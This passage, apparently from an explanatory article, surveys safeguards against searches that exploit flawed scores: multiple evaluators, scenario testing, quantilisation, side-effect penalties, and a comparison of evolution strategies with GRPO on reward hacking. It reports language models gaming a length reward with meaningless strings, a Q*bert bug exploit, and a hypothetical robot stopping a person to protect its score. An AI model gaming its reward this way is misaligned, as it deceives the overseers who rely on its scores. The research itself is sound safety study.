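The team proposes a stopping signal that needs no outside judges. The model writes answers with access to the rubric, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without it. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's rubric-based score peaked. The signal therefore helps against a careless evaluator, but it can't detect an incomplete rubric because it measures how well the model has learned that rubric.

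### Combining several evaluators

A designer can include a second measure in the score instead of withholding it, but the ranking then depends on how the designer combines the two. A with H scores 59 on records and 14 on call-outs, while A with D scores 35 on both. Averaging puts A with H ahead, by 36.5 to 35, because its higher score on records outweighs its lower score on call-outs. Taking the lower of the two figures puts A with D ahead, by 35 to 14. With the minimum, a candidate gets an inflated score only if every measure overrates it.

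Requiring several evaluators to approve each candidate works if they fail on different candidates. If each of three evaluators wrongly approves 1% of candidates, independently of the others, all three will wrongly approve one candidate in a million. A search that tries a million candidates will still find one of these on average. If the three share a fault that affects one candidate in a thousand, the same search will find about a thousand, and adding a fourth evaluator with the same fault won't help.

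Taking the minimum of the evaluators' scores also requires a common scale, since a figure in thousands of pounds would never be the lower one. It penalises any candidate the evaluators disagree about, including a good design so unusual that one of them misjudges it.

Designers can require every evaluator to accept a candidate instead of seeking the lowest cost. Vesper's reviewer, for example, discarded suspected exploits. The rubric experiment suggests choosing evaluators that apply different criteria. The panel's three models came from different companies, yet with the rubric they favoured answers that they rated worse without it. Removing the rubric exposed the flaw, which adding more judges with the same rubric would probably not have done.

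### Testing across many scenarios

The plan with A, B and F prevents one injury fewer than the plan with A and D if D prevents 21, but two more if D prevents 18 and five more if D prevents 15. The town would choose A, B and F if it scored plans by either their average or their worst result across the three forecasts. Testing plans under several forecasts limits the damage from an error in any one of them, but H will score well in all of them if they all assume that injuries are recorded as before.

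Finding rare failures takes many tests. If a controller fails in 1% of situations, 100 scenarios drawn at random will miss the fault 37% of the time, and 300 will miss it 5% of the time. Those figures hold only for scenarios that played no part in selection. A search that uses the same 300 scenarios in every generation favours controllers that succeed in them, so the final test needs new scenarios. Lehman notes that experiments in evolutionary robotics have often tested robots only in the situations they evolved in, so researchers have little idea how badly a robot might behave elsewhere.

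He suggests using evolution to search deliberately for failures. Quality-diversity search could collect many different scenarios in which a policy fails, much as researchers have used it to collect images that an image classifier confidently mislabels. Goldsby and Cheng had earlier used novelty search to probe the hidden behaviour of a robot's navigation system and a car's door-locking control. Such a search can find faults that random tests would almost never hit, but only faults that the simulator can represent.

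Training will still miss some situations. For those, Lehman points to the principle from work on reward design that people should trust a fitness function only in situations like those its designer had in mind. A robot that detects surroundings unlike any in its training could ask a person or switch to a simpler controller that people already know to be safe. This depends on the robot recognising unfamiliar situations, so the designer has to test that ability too.

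### Quantilisation

All the safeguards so far need someone to find a measure, an evaluator or a scenario without the flaw, but quantilisation does not. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that is told to win money on the stock market and pursues that goal regardless of whether it causes a crash.

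The designer starts with a base distribution, a trusted way of generating options, such as having the town's engineers draft plans as they normally would. The program ranks the options by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q, rather than taking the best. Options within that fraction keep their relative probabilities from the base distribution. With q = 10% and 1,000 drafted plans, the program picks one of the 100 highest-scoring plans at random.

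This limits how much more likely any option can become. An option outside the top tenth has no chance of being picked, and an option inside it becomes ten times as likely as before. For any harm h that is never negative:

```
expected harm  =  sum over options of  p(x) × h(x)
               ≤  sum over options of  (b(x) / q) × h(x)
               =  (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution
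```

Here b(x) is the probability of option x under the base distribution, and p(x) is its probability after quantilisation. If the engineers' plans cause an average of 0.2 extra injuries a year through unlisted effects, a plan drawn with q = 10% will cause at most 2 a year on average, even if nobody knows what those effects are.

Suppose one in 200 of the engineers' plans contains H. Those plans all score in the top tenth, so choosing at random from that tenth raises the chance of getting H from 0.5% to 5%. An ordinary search for the best score would choose H with certainty.

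The strength of the guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If the town drew evenly from its 44 affordable plans instead, seven of them, or 16%, would contain H. Those seven have the highest scores on records, so every plan in the top tenth would contain H and quantilisation would give no protection. Quantilisation could also multiply a small risk of catastrophe in ordinary plans by ten, which may be far too much.

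The method gives weaker protection when applied to each step separately. If a controller draws each of three successive decisions from the top tenth, a harmful sequence of three can become 1,000 times as likely. Ranking whole policies and drawing once limits the increase to a factor of ten.

Quantilisation also gives up some performance. If scores under the base distribution follow a bell curve, options in the top tenth average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.6 between score and true value, their true value averages 1.05 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.5 for the highest-scoring of 100 candidates and 2.3 for the highest-scoring of 10,000. A smaller q would increase the gain but weaken the guarantee. The forum post *When to use quantilization* argues, within its own simple model, that drawing from the top is worthwhile if some fairly common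 options are much better than typical ones. Otherwise it recommends imitating the base distribution.

The bound does not hold for an ordinary genetic algorithm. Taking the best of ten drafted plans makes no plan more than ten times as likely, but breeding from the winners for 50 generations can produce plans that the engineers would almost never have drafted. A designer who wants the guarantee has to give up breeding, or at least know how likely the base distribution was to produce each child. Support for quantilisation is so far mathematical, and *explained simply quantilizers*, another forum post, calls the proposal "just theoretical".

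### Penalties for side effects

If nobody can list all the harms a robot might do, the designer could penalise it for any change to its surroundings. The robot would then lose points for knocking over a vase, even if the designer never thought of vases. Lehman mentions research on this approach and thinks evolutionary computation could adapt it.

It is hard to decide which changes to penalize. Delivering a parcel moves the parcel and opens a door, so a penalty on every change also discourages the delivery. Suppose the robot loses 10 points for each object it displaces, and would lose 15 points for the time taken by a detour around the vase. It will knock the vase over. A higher penalty would protect the vase, but would also make the robot take a long detour to avoid nudging a chair, unless someone has specified that vases matter more.

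The designer also has to choose what to compare the result with. If it is compared with the room as it was at the start, the robot loses points when a person moves a chair, and may score better by stopping the person from moving it. Comparing the result with how the room would have been if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but requires a model that can predict how the room would have been.

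Some harmful candidates change very little. Measure H alters no streets, so penalizing changes to the roads would make it look even better compared with measures that prevent injuries by rebuilding junctions.

Even an accurate penalty doesn't protect anything while the search is running. Lehman points out that a robot may have to break a vase, and lose points for it, before it learns to avoid vases. Mutating a careful controller may also produce a careless one. Breaking a vase in a simulator does no harm, but the robot can only learn to avoid vases there if the simulated room contains one. Lehman doubts that evolution in real rooms can be made safe without human oversight, because somebody has to supply an accurate model of what is dangerous, provide labelled examples, or stand by to stop the robot. One technique he mentions trains a second model on a person's interventions, so that it can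 block dangerous actions when the person is no longer watching.

### Whether evolution strategies exploit rewards less

Some search methods may be less prone than others to exploiting a flawed score. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) claim this of evolution strategies applied to all the weights of a language model.

Their method keeps one model. In each round, it makes a small population of copies, 30 in several experiments, and adds different random noise to the weights of each. It scores the copies, then shifts the original weights towards the noise in copies that scored above average and away from the noise in those that scored below. The experiments compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each question from one model and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

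The test of exploitation used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and rewarded short answers without checking whether they were right. The team also measured divergence, which is how far the model's answers had moved from those of the original. GRPO could include a penalty for divergence, while the evolution strategy had none. Each row covers four runs of 1,000 iterations:

| Method | Divergence penalty | Reward | Divergence | Exploits seen |
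|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| Evolution strategy, less noise | none | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| Evolution strategy, more noise | none | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

The exploits were short strings of meaningless symbols. The averages exclude the models that produced these strings, so the GRPO figures in the first two rows cover only the runs that went well.

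The evolution strategy reached a high reward with less divergence and much more consistent results. But GRPO also avoided exploits once its penalty was large enough, and its best reward was nearly as high. The evolution strategy's advantage was that it didn't require finding the right penalty. The evidence that it avoids exploits is limited, since the table covers only eight runs of it, on one model and one task. A method that exploited the reward in 30% of runs would still have about a 6% chance of producing eight runs without exploits. The paper's statement that evolution strategies are "inherently less susceptible" is much stronger than this evidence supports.

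Qiu and colleagues attribute the result to what each method optimises. An evolution strategy improves the average reward of a cloud of slightly altered models. For example, an honest model and all its neighbours might score 0.8, while an exploiting model scores 1.0. If 40% of the exploiting model's neighbours lose the exploit and score 0.3, and the rest score 1.0, its cloud averages only 0.72 and the search favours the honest model. If only 10% lose the exploit, the cloud averages 0.93 and the search favours the exploiting model. The explanation therefore depends on exploits being fragile, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for their account of how the noise smooths the reward. They also suggest that reinforcement learning has more chances to find a single exploiting symbol because it adds randomness at every token.

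Readers on the forum LessWrong questioned this in comments on *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*. One saw no reason why exploits should be more fragile than legitimate solutions. Another pointed out that a single exploiting copy with a huge reward would pull the model's weights towards its own. The paper's normalisation of rewards reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. In a population of 30 where one copy scores 100 and the others score 1, the exploiting copy gets a normalised reward of 5.4 and each of the others gets −0.19. The post mentions "a couple of examples" of exploits by the evolution strategy, but the paper reports none.

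An evolution strategy applied to the weights of a network had already produced a clear counterexample, a policy that collected nearly a million points from a bug in Q\*bert. That exploit was evidently robust enough to work despite the noise.

Low divergence is weak evidence of safety. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows that distance from the original model alone can't rank methods by their vulnerability, which also depends on where the scoring defect lies. For example, raising the probability of one harmful answer from one in a million to one in a hundred gives a divergence of only about 0.08. Quantilisation with q = 10% would have limited that answer's probability to one in 100,000.

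*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), a later study, casts doubt on the idea that evolution strategies make only mild changes. It found that the weights of models trained this way changed much more than those of models trained with GRPO, and that the models lost skills they had before. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply that most of the change in the weights has little effect, and that overfitting to small training sets better explains the forgetting. With suitable settings, their models largely kept their other abilities.

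They also found that GRPO raised the chance that a single answer was correct by more than the evolution strategy did, but often made answers more alike. After training on school mathematics problems, GRPO models were less likely than the original to find a correct answer in 16 or 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons, while the evolution strategy raised that likelihood on average. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports a similar advantage for evolution strategies on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Keeping a variety of correct answers is useful, but it differs from resisting a flawed score, which none of these three studies set out to test.

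Other work gives mixed support. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploits in 12–16% of attempts by a DeepSeek model trained mainly with reinforcement learning, and in 0.4–0.8% by a sibling model trained mainly on examples. This suggests that reinforcement learning is risky, but it doesn't show that evolution strategies would do better. Much of what evolution strategies offer is better exploration and credit assignment, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes from small simulated worlds that these may not be enough to remove exploits.

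A LessWrong commenter proposed testing the explanation more directly by making small random changes to the weights of models that have learned to exploit the reward, then measuring the reward again. If these changes destroy exploits no faster than they destroy legitimate solutions, the explanation is wrong.
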